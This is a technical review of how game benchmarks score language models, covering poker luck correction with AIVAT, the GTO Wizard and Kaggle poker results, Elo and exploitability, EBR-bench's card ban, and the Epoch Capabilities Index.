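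The ban therefore makes EBR-bench a better test of some skills, especially managing fatigue, but it narrows the original question of whether a model can learn how to score well by playing. The benchmark now tests whether a model can do so while playing in the way that Epoch AI considers the heart of the game. If Epoch AI banned every dominant strategy that a model found, the scores would become a weaker and weaker measure of the ability to discover strategies.

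To limit this problem, Epoch AI plans to run new models both with and without the card. The results with the card won't appear on the main leaderboard, but the two scores together would show whether a model can find an unusually strong strategy and how well it plays when there isn't one.

The ban also makes the comparison with people less fair. The human results on Epoch AI's charts all come from games played before the ban, when the card was available, but the newest models have to play without it. Epoch AI says that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have averaged above the median human and have sometimes matched the best one. Any such result without the card is more impressive than it looks on the chart, at least compared with that of the top human player, who relied on the card.

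### Models that improve with practice

At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means that a model did worse after eight practice playthroughs than when it had to do its best immediately. Epoch AI attributes these results to poor note-taking, and a model that trusted a mistaken note could play worse than one with no notes.

By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting. Other leading models gained two to three objectives. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

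The smaller gains are less certain than the largest one. If a model's score has a standard deviation of two objectives across runs, and each average comes from five runs, the learning score has a standard error of about 1.3 objectives. Luck could then explain a gain of two objectives, but almost certainly not a gain of five.

Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies three later models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. But Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, which most people would also call substantial. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5.5's gain came from a single setting, while the three later models improved more consistently.

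The comparison with humans probably understates what these models can do. The human learning score may be too high, because early playthroughs didn't count and at least one participant's result came partly from a card that new models can't use. Models also had to learn through summaries and notes they wrote themselves, a set-up the auditors thought held them back.

The newer models benefit from repeated play. This contradicts the broader lesson Epoch AI drew from the flat scores in July, that repeated play does little for a model in a game unlike those it trained on. Knowing the game beforehand is a poor explanation for the improvement, because it would have helped the models in the short runs as well. Training on similar long tasks might explain it, and so might better notes. The two are hard to separate, since a developer who trains a model on long tasks is probably also training it to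 keep useful notes.

A direct test would be to give GPT-5.5 the notes from Fable 5.2's practice playthroughs. If GPT-5.5 then played much better, the newer model's advantage would lie mostly in working out what to write down. If GPT-5.5 still took two fatigue per round, the newer model would also have to be better at using what it had learned.

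## Separating skill from luck

Shuffling prevents models from memorising a card game, but it also gives one player better cards than the other. In poker, even a pair of aces loses to a random hand about 15% of the time, and a strong player can lose for weeks. A test that relies on random deals therefore needs a great many of them or a correction for luck.

### How many hands it takes

Suppose one player beats another by an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, a good rate for a professional, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. Over 100 hands, luck typically moves the total by about 100 big blinds, far more than the expected gain of 5. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so the two become equal at 40,000 hands.

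Testers usually want more certainty than that. If *s* is the standard deviation per hand, the average over *n* hands has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. Setting this margin equal to the true edge *d* gives

*n* = (1.96 × *s* / *d*)²

With *s* = 10 and *d* = 0.05, the answer is 392², or about 154,000 hands. With that many hands, the test would still show a clear lead only about half the time, because the measured edge is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80% chance of a clear lead requires about 314,000 hands, and halving the edge quadruples both figures.

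In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands. Professionals consider a loss of that size huge, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that it was only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulations of no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds per hand. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a margin of error of 9 big blinds per hundred, almost exactly what Claudico lost.

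### Replaying the same deals

The simplest remedy is to play each deal twice, with the players exchanging seats the second time. Take two invented deals between models A and B, with results in big blinds:

| Deal | A's result, first play | A's result, seats exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +22 | −18 |
| 2 | −9 | +11 |

In the first deal, A wins 22 big blinds with much better cards than B, but B wins only 18 with the same cards after they swap seats. In the second deal, A loses 9 with the worse cards, then wins 11 with the better ones. The first plays alone suggest that A gains 6.5 big blinds per hand. The average over all four hands is 1.5, because each player has held the better cards once in each deal.

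Dai and colleagues used this method in their poker matches, and *GENSTRAT* used it for its generated games. The method doesn't remove all the luck. If A folds early in the first play and B calls with the same cards in the second, the later cards affect the result in only one of the two plays. Players who choose randomly between actions, as good poker players must, can also be lucky in their choices.

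Models can't swap seats in a one-player game, but testers can give every model the same seeds so that none gets an easier set of games. Chen and colleagues' fifteen equally strong versions of one Slay the Spire 2 network all won or all lost on 217 of the 1,000 seeds. If the seed made no difference and each version won 77% of its games, all fifteen would get the same result on only about 2% of seeds. Some seeds are evidently easier than others, so using the same ones helps, but on most seeds small differences in play still changed the result.

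Shared seeds remove less of the luck when there are many players. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a contest at a ten-player table, gave several models the same pair of aces in the same hand. Their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467, partly because the other players responded differently.

### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how lucky a player was and subtracts that estimate from the result. Burch and colleagues designed it so that the estimate averages zero.

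Suppose a player is waiting for the last shared card, which has a 1/4 chance of being good for them and a 3/4 chance of being bad. A program estimates that they will win 30 chips after a good card and lose 6 after a bad one, so its estimate before the card appears is 1/4 × 30 − 3/4 × 6 = 3 chips. AIVAT adds to the player's result the estimate before the card minus the estimate after it. This lowers the result by 27 chips after a good card (3 − 30) and raises it by 9 after a bad one (3 + 6).

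The average correction is 1/4 × (−27) + 3/4 × 9 = 0, so over many hands the player's expected score stays the same. This holds even if the program's estimates are wrong. Say the player really wins 26 after a good card and loses 4 after a bad one:

| Last card | Probability | Real result | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | +26 | −27 | −1 |
| Bad | 3/4 | −4 | +9 | +5 |
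| Average | | +3.5 | 0 | +3.5 |

Both averages are 3.5, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 30 chips to 6. In general, if outcome *a* has probability *p*(*a*) and estimated value *v*(*a*), the correction is the sum of *p*(*a*)*v*(*a*) over all outcomes, minus the estimated value of the outcome that occurred. The correction averages zero because the expected value of the subtracted term equals the sum. Better estimates reduce the noise further, and bad ones can fail to reduce it, but neither changes the expected score.

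AIVAT makes the same correction for a player's random choices, if the tester knows their probabilities. It also replaces the player's actual hand with an average over all the hands they could have held, given how they played. In Burch and colleagues' no-limit games, these steps together cut the standard deviation from about 13 big blinds per hand to 4. The number of hands a test needs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this reduces it to about a tenth.

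Most of this saving depends on knowing one player's policy. When two language models play each other, the tester doesn't know the probabilities behind either one's choices and can correct only for the cards. In the same simulations, correcting for cards alone cut the standard deviation by 18%, which reduces the number of hands needed by about a third.

AIVAT also fails if someone chooses the value estimates after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. When they tuned the estimates on those same hands to make the corrected results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. When they tuned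 for statistical significance instead, they could get significant results both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. The correction averages zero only if the estimates don't depend on which cards came up, so testers have to choose them beforehand.

### Language models against a near-perfect opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), from a company that makes poker study software, is the clearest application of AIVAT to language models. The opponent is the company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to a Nash equilibrium. This program beat Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands.

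Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em without tools. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. Because the company knows its program's policy, it can use the full version of AIVAT, and Provost and colleagues put the saving at ten times fewer hands. The table gives results in big blinds per hundred hands. (The paper's summary table mixes margins of one and two standard errors, so these figures come from its detailed results.)

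| Player | Corrected result | Standard error | Chips actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
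| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |
| Random moves | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

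The last column shows why the correction matters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips from GTO Wizard AI, which plays far better than they do. GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per hundred hands, but averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for the program's unlucky choices leaves a loss of 17.8.

A perfect player would break even, so the best model fell 16 big blinds short of perfect play. That is about three times what a strong professional wins, but professionals win that much against other people, and none played in this test. Slumbot is a better comparison because it played the same program, and it lost by about as much as the top five entries did. GPT-4o and Grok 4 did no better than a player who folds whenever possible.

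The top five entries are too close to rank. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 6.2 big blinds per hundred hands, and the standard error of that difference is 6.0. GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.4 lost about 40 fewer big blinds per hundred hands with extra-high reasoning than with none, and that difference is also very unlikely to be luck.

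*PokerSkill* reports later results against the same opponent, in which GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 big blinds per hundred hands. That isn't clearly better than GPT-5.3's result. With expert advice at each decision, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 ± 2.1. This improvement is probably real if the margins are single standard errors, as the one *PokerSkill* gives for Opus 4.6 is. With the same advice, Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell from 17.0 to 8.7, but the second figure has a margin of 6.4, so luck could explain the change.

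Some of the models' losses came from misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 mistook two cards of different suits for suited cards, or the reverse, in about 2% of hands. It usually made the mistake before the flop and carried it through the rest of the hand. Earlier models made worse errors. GPT-4 once concluded from a board with three fives that both players had five of a kind.

Provost and colleagues also found that the models' play was too predictable. When GPT-5.3 faced a raise before the flop, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have worked out what it held. The scores mostly don't reflect this weakness because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. A player who takes a sound action too often loses nothing against an equilibrium policy, just as a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors at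 random. The models would probably lose more against an opponent that looked for patterns.

### Two contests between models

Vals AI and Kaggle had language models play each other, so neither could use the full version of AIVAT. They dealt with luck in other ways:

| | Provost and colleagues | Vals AI | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Two players, one fixed opponent | Ten players at a table | Two players, every pair of models |
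| Hands | 5,000 per model | 20,000 in total, 17 models | 180,000 per model, 10 models |
| Chips | Reset every hand | Carry over for 100 hands | Reset every hand |
| Control of luck | AIVAT | Repeated seeds with different seatings | Each deal replayed with seats exchanged |
| Ranking rule | Corrected big blinds per 100 hands | TrueSkill rating, lowered for uncertainty | Big blinds per 100 hands |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of each result | TrueSkill's own estimate for each model | 95% intervals |

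At Vals AI's table, a model that lost all its chips was out for the rest of the 100-hand game. A single bad hand could decide a model's result, so the 20,000 hands amount to only about 200 results. For the first ten models, Vals AI played ten seeds with ten random seatings each. Rotating the models through the seats would have balanced them better, because with random seatings a model has about a 35% chance of never getting a particular seat on a given seed.

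GPT-5.2 came first in December 2025 with a rating of 1131.8, and DeepSeek V3.2 had 1090.3. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's default settings and the two ratings are about equally uncertain, GPT-5.2 should finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. By the formula above, distinguishing 57% from an even chance takes about 200 games that include both models, but the average model played fewer than 120. Vals AI also reports that the same model's chip count varied widely from seed to seed. TrueSkill treats each game as new evidence, so reusing seeds may make its ratings look more certain than they are. The results can probably separate the leaders from a weak player such as Llama 4 Maverick, but they don't establish the order near the top. Luck might also partly explain why GPT-5.1 finished seven places below the older GPT-5.

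*Game Arena* reports on a much larger contest, run by Kaggle, in which each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for 900,000 hands in all. Models played the hands in episodes of 100. Within an episode, a model could read the record of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent had held. Because one hand could influence the next, the researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole episodes instead of single hands.

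GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per hundred hands, followed by o3 with 29.7, Grok 4 with 27.1, Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 12.8 and Gemini 3 Flash with 5.5. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast each lost between 10 and 19, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9.

These data support ranking GPT-5.2 first and GPT-5 mini last, because neither one's interval overlaps with any other model's. The intervals of the two Claude models overlap, as do those of the three models just above GPT-5 mini. The difference of 2.6 big blinds per hundred hands between o3 and Grok 4 is too small to rank them. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, each model's margin of error would be about 6 big blinds per hundred hands if exchanging seats did not reduce the variance.

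A different ranking rule would also have changed the order. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third in chips because it won very heavily against a few of them, especially GPT-5 mini. A model's average score depends on who else is playing, and GPT-5 mini's losses alone raised the average score of the other nine by about 10 big blinds per hundred hands.

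In February 2026 Kaggle also streamed a knockout tournament among the top eight models on its poker leaderboard, as Kelly announced. A knockout is a poor way to find the best player, because a model with a 60% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only about 22% of the time.

### What a result costs

Provost and colleagues spent $5,208 to test 14 model configurations. GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning accounted for $1,915 of that, or about 38 cents per hand, and took 636 hours, or nearly eight minutes per hand. Without AIVAT, testing that one model on the 154,000 hands in the earlier calculation would cost about $59,000 at the same rate.

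Long games give less information per dollar than short ones because the model makes hundreds of decisions, all of which cost money, to produce a single result. Suppose two models win 50% and 60% of their runs at a deck-building game. Each would need about 190 runs to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 10 points. At $10 a run, the two sets would cost about $3,800 in total, and narrowing the margin to 5 points would cost about four times as much. AgenticSTS used ten games per condition, which is far too few to measure differences of this size.

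AIVAT could in principle help here too, because the odds of every draw are available from the game engine. AIVAT would also need an estimate of the chance of winning from each position, which a program like AlphaDefect might supply.

Testers can also save money by choosing their matches better. *Game Arena* lists its fixed number of hands per pair as a weakness, because a lopsided pairing needs far fewer hands than a close one. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a scheduler that concentrates on pairs whose order is still uncertain. It saved 61.7% of the episodes across ten games. A counting error inflated the savings for the two team games, but the scheduler saved 61.9% across the other eight.

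Testers can save more by watching the results and stopping once one model is clearly ahead, but only if the margin of error allows for repeated checks. With an ordinary margin, every check adds another chance of a false lead arising by luck. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated a leaderboard with no real difference between the models, and stopping at the first favourable check produced a false winner 61% of the time. The paper uses wider margins that remain valid however often the tester checks.

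These margins work well with AIVAT, which reduced the variance by a median factor of 54 in 71,439 hands played by language models. Uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as AIVAT-corrected results to reach a margin of one big blind per hand. But that margin, equal to 100 big blinds per hundred hands, is too wide to separate any two of Kaggle's top nine models. The factor of 74 also comes from a method whose guarantee holds only approximately in a finite sample. With a stricter method, the factor fell to 1.37.

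### Scoring decisions instead of results

Testers can address the cost problem by scoring each decision, which gives them plenty of data from one long game. A run of Slay the Spire 2 produces one win or loss but about 800 choices. Joshi got roughly ten times as many scored events by checking beliefs on every turn instead of only at captures, and needed no expert to score them because the program had logged the answers.

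Moves are harder to score than beliefs because no log records which move was best. In poker, a solver can compare a model's action with near-equilibrium play, but the solver may count a bluff as a mistake even if the opponent in that match folds to every bet. Slay the Spire 2 has no solver, and a program that loses a quarter of its runs would sometimes mark down a better player's moves if used as the judge. Mage-Bench uses Claude Opus to judge Magic moves, but the benchmark's developer calls the analysis unreliable.

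A model's rank also depends on what is scored. *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven models play 50 tournaments and rated them on nine aspects of their play. Claude won the most chips but came fifth on the average of the nine ratings, while Grok came first on that average and second in chips. With only 1,000 hands, the chip totals could easily be due to luck. But the average depends on which aspects were chosen and on weighting them equally, so it isn't necessarily a better measure of skill.

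Playing more hands won't correct a judge's bias. Suppose a judge wrongly deducts half a big blind for a certain kind of sound bluff, and a model makes that bluff once every ten hands. The model's score will be 5 big blinds per hundred hands too low, as much as a good professional's entire edge, whether it plays a thousand hands or a million. A bad value estimate in AIVAT does less harm. If the tester fixed the estimate in advance, it leaves more noise in the score without biasing it, and playing more hands reduces that noise.

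## Comparing models across opponents, games and versions

Removing the luck from a poker score doesn't make it comparable with a win rate at Slay the Spire. The two scores have different units, and zero and the maximum mean different things in each.

| Score | Example | Meaning of zero | Meaning of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per hand | Poker, in big blinds per hundred hands | The model broke even with these opponents | Depends on the opponent; against a perfect one, the best possible average is zero |
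| Rating | Mage-Bench | Nothing, because the starting number is arbitrary | No maximum exists |
| Win rate at a set difficulty | Slay the Spire | The model lost every run | The model won every run, so only a harder setting can separate the best models |
| Objectives reached | EBR-bench | The model reached none | The model reached all 21, as the best human player did |
| Calibration error | Brier score in secret-king chess | Every forecast was certain and right | At 1, every forecast was certain and wrong |

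One remedy is to rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. In the poker results of Provost and colleagues, random play lost 284.9 big blinds per hundred hands, and a perfect player would break even. On this scale, GPT-5.3 scores 0.94 and GPT-4 scores 0.52, but a player who folds whenever possible scores 0.77, even though that takes no skill. If constant folding is set to 0 instead, GPT-5.3 drops to 0.75 and GPT-4 falls below zero. Both baselines are reasonable, so an average over several rescaled games depends partly on which one the tester picked for each game.

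### Elo ratings

When models play each other, testers often turn the results into Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the formula for the probability that player A beats player B, where *R* is a player's rating:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

With a lead of 400 points, A is expected to win about 91% of games, and with a lead of 100, 64%. With a ten-point lead, the figure is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4%. The top two models in Mage-Bench's second season were ten points apart. If Mage-Bench uses the usual scale, confirming that lead would take about 4,600 games between them, by the sample-size formula from the poker example.

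After each game, the system adds to a player's rating a multiple of the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted one. With the common multiplier of 32, a player with a ten-point lead, and therefore a 51.4% chance of winning, gains 15.6 points for a win, which is more than the lead itself.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their games, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. Each player wins half of their games overall, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings stop moving once each player's predicted total wins match their actual total, which is already true here, so playing more games wouldn't correct the predictions. If the first two results reflected positions on a single scale, A would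 be 141 points above C and would win 69% of their games, but A wins only 40%.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second beat a program called Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to a pool of eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

Ratings also depend on which other players are in the pool. If a tester adds an exact copy of B to the three players above, A has two opponents it usually beats and C has two it usually loses to. A's rating settles about 35 points above C's, although C still beats A 60% of the time. This could easily happen on a leaderboard that lists several versions of one company's model.

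The size of a lead can be misleading even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. The order is clear, but under the Elo formula the first two results imply that A should beat C only 57% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games have a consistent order but leads that don't add up, though the Go programs show that some games have no consistent order.

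Balduzzi and colleagues propose two fixes. One gives each player extra numbers that describe cyclic strengths, and it correctly predicted the favourite in all three Go pairings. The other, Nash averaging, weights each opponent by solving a game over the table of results. Copies of a player split its weight, so A, B and C in the example above would stay tied. A simpler safeguard is to publish the full table of head-to-head results so that readers can spot cycles themselves.

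### What a perfect opponent could win

A model can have a good record because its opponents never found its weaknesses. Exploitability measures those weaknesses by how much more a perfect opponent who knew the model's exact policy could win from it than from an equilibrium player.

Kuhn poker makes this easy to calculate. In equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack one time in three and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Suppose another second player always bluffs with the jack, and both second players face the same two opponents. Both opponents start by checking and call bets with the king, but one always folds the queen to a bet and the other always calls with it. The second players' average results, in chips per hand, are as follows.

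| Second player | Against the opponent who folds the queen | Against the opponent who calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | +1/18 | +1/18 |
| Constant bluffer | +1/6 | −1/6 |

The constant bluffer wins three times as much from the timid opponent as the equilibrium player does, so a leaderboard full of timid players would rank the bluffer higher. No opponent can do better against the bluffer than the one who always calls. The bluffer's exploitability is therefore 1/6 + 1/18, or 2/9 of a chip per hand.

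Full-sized poker is too large to calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against a bot, but *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) gives a lower bound with little computation. After every action, a program with access to the bot's policy updates the probability of each hand the bot might hold, then picks the most profitable move on the assumption that nobody bets again. The program plays by the rules, so a perfect opponent must win at least as much on average as the program does.

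In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs won or lost their matches against each other by less than 2.4 big blinds per hundred hands. Lisý and Bowling tested two of the three, along with two older programs, and found that each could lose more than 318 big blinds per hundred hands, while folding every hand would lose only 75. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost its competition match against the more exploitable Slumbot, so their head-to-head result ranked the two in the wrong order of exploitability.

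The method can't show that a player is safe. Lisý and Bowling's program lost heavily to one test program when it used only the bet sizes that the test program had prepared for, but an exact calculation showed that a perfect player could beat the test program using only those sizes.

Applying the method to a language model would be expensive, because the tester needs to know what the model would do with each of the 1,326 hands it might hold. With a single bet size to consider, testing one hand could take over 1,300 times the usual computation. Provost and colleagues paid 38 cents per hand for GPT-5.4, so at that rate the test would cost about $500 per hand, before any repeated sampling to estimate the model's probabilities. Smaller games are more practical. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* comes with software that calculates exact exploitability in five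 large games, though it was built to study specially trained programs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) estimated the exploitability of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker by training new opponents to beat it.

For language models, most of the evidence is indirect. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that some of the larger models matched or beat poker programs that don't approximate an equilibrium, but lost to one that does. The reasoning traces in *Beyond Reasoning* show that OpenAI's o3 didn't adapt to its opponents or look for habits to exploit. If models like this played only each other, they would rarely exploit each other's weaknesses.

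### Fixed opponents and changing pools

Scores against a fixed opponent stay comparable over time, provided that nobody changes the opponent. Provost and colleagues plan to keep improving GTO Wizard AI, so later results will be comparable only if they keep the old version available. A fixed opponent also stops being useful once every model beats it, and developers can train a model to exploit its habits. A near-equilibrium opponent has few such habits, but it also doesn't take advantage of a model's predictable play.

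A pool of models gets stronger as new ones join, so the test stays hard. But its ratings are relative, so a model can lose rating points without playing worse. Keeping a few unchanged programs in the pool would give testers a fixed reference.

The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Grok 4 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in Kaggle's poker contest, but against GTO Wizard AI it lost about twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro and 2.7 times as much as Opus 4.5. In the second test, Grok 4 had no weak models to win chips from, though the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

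### What else has to match

Reasoning effort affects both a model's score and the cost of testing it. Provost and colleagues paid $1,041 to test GPT-5.3 at extra-high effort and $288 at high effort, and the results differed by well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost twice as much as GPT-5.3 did at extra-high effort, but cost only $72 to test. A buyer with a fixed budget might rank these models differently from a researcher who wants to know how well they can play at their best.

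Prompts and tools can also change how models rank. In *PokerSkill*, expert guidance at each decision cut Claude Opus 4.6's loss from 20.4 to 8.0 big blinds per hundred hands. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 without guidance, although luck could explain the gap between 8.0 and 13.2. In video games, Hu and colleagues found that 60% of runs beat random play without their harness and 86.7% did with it. In the courtroom game Ace Attorney, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8 points and o1 scored 3 without the harness. With it, Gemini scored 7 and o1 scored 16, though all four scores come from single runs. Scores varied even between carefully written prompts, but automatic prompt optimisation reduced this variation by 34% to 64% in the number puzzle 2048.

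Testers also need a common rule for illegal moves. Lucca's harness ended the turn, while TCG-Bench substituted a random legal move. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a set of 100 positions from an undisclosed game, gives no credit for an illegal move or an answer without a move.

Testers need a rule for scoring unfinished games. Suppose a model wins 50 games, loses 30 and runs out of time in 20. Its win rate is 50% if the unfinished games count as losses, 60% if they count as half a win, and 62.5% if the tester drops them. Dropping them raises the win rate of a model that stalls when it is losing.

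The rules and the date matter because games and models change. EBR-bench's scores come from before and after a card ban, and the Slay the Spire 2 results come from several versions of the game. Developers can also update a model without renaming it, so Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o from different days as separate models.

Whether a system plays better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. AlphaDefect's 76.7% win rate with the Defect is about five times the rate in uploaded human runs, but well below the 95% that Epoch AI estimates for top players.

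### Valet's 21 card games

Testing the same players on many games with fixed rules removes some of these problems. In *Valet*, Goadrich, Morenville and Piette (2026) assembled 21 traditional card games for this purpose, including Hearts, Cribbage, Rummy, Go Fish and Leduc hold'em. They built the set for game-playing algorithms and haven't tested language models on it.

Five software collections include card games, but no game appears in all five, and the rules of a shared game often differ between collections. Goadrich and colleagues therefore wrote each game in RECYCLE, a language for describing card games, with one variant and a fixed number of players. Their version of Hearts, for example, leaves out passing cards before play.

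Goadrich and colleagues ran each game 100 times with random players and 100 times with a search program in the first seat. At each decision, the program made ten guesses at the hidden cards and searched possible continuations of each. It outscored random play in every game except Cuckoo, in which players swap single cards and one player loses. Its advantage was largest in Rummy and very small in Go Fish and Crazy Eights. They suspect that the program did badly in those two games because it ignored what other players' actions reveal about their cards.

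The same program can therefore look strong or barely better than random depending on the game. A tester who reported only Rummy would exaggerate the program's general skill. *Valet* makes such selective reporting harder, but its games still use different scoring scales, with scores ranging from 0 to over 200 in Klaverjassen and limited to 0 or 1 in Agram. Most of its games last between 10 and 100 decisions, partly because Goadrich and colleagues play most of them for only one round. They suggest a companion set of modern games with mechanics such as deck-building, which would be closer to Slay the Spire.

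### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts very different benchmarks, including EBR-bench, on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming, knowledge or computer use. A few use games, including chess puzzles, *Mystery Game Puzzles* and BALROG, a collection of video games.

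The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score, from 0 to 1, is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

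The statistical fit estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them. With enough such links, the fit can compare models that have few tests in common. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for each model. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo, zero has no meaning and there is no maximum.

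The index describes each model with one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accept that one number isn't enough but chose it for simplicity. Their first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted model explained 71% of the variation on average. It underestimated Claude models on a programming test and overestimated them on a test that involves images, so companies' priorities evidently affect scores too.

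Epoch AI's index requires scores between 0 and 1. EBR-bench qualifies because its score is the share of 21 objectives met. Chips per hand can fall outside that range, and Epoch AI excludes Elo-style ratings for the same reason, so most of the poker and Magic results could not enter the index in their current form. The index also uses each model's highest score across different settings, which favours models that have been tested in more settings. It lists EBR-bench only once, even though the benchmark's rules and scoring have changed, but lists the old and new versions of the mathematics test FrontierMath separately.

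Epoch AI also plots EBR-bench scores against the index, with a line for the expected score. A model above the line plays Earthborne Rangers better than expected from its general capability. This plot may be more useful than including the game in an average, because it separates a model's skill at the game from its overall capability. However, the score and the index aren't fully independent, since EBR-bench is an input to the index.

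### Whether rankings agree

If games measure a general ability, models should rank similarly across games and on other tests. Studies usually check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. It warns that comparing old models with new ones inflates these figures. For example, suppose five old and five new models take two tests, every new model beats every old one on both, and the order within each generation is random on each test. The rank correlation will average about 0.76, even though a model's rank within its generation on one test doesn't help predict its rank on the other.

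*GENSTRAT* has the most relevant evidence on card games. Besides the new games described earlier, it tested models on ten generated card games without betting, in which players drafted cards, played them for their effects or made choices at the same time as an opponent. The models' ranking in these games correlated at 0.83 with the original leaderboard, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 0.95. Skill at the original games was therefore not just skill at betting, but the models again differed widely in strength.

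Other studies disagree about how closely games follow ordinary tests:

- In *The Token Games* (2026), models write puzzles for each other to solve. All 15 correlations between its measures and expert-written benchmarks were statistically significant.
- *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) tests models on challenges based on the television series Squid Game. Its results had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and low correlations with two other benchmarks.
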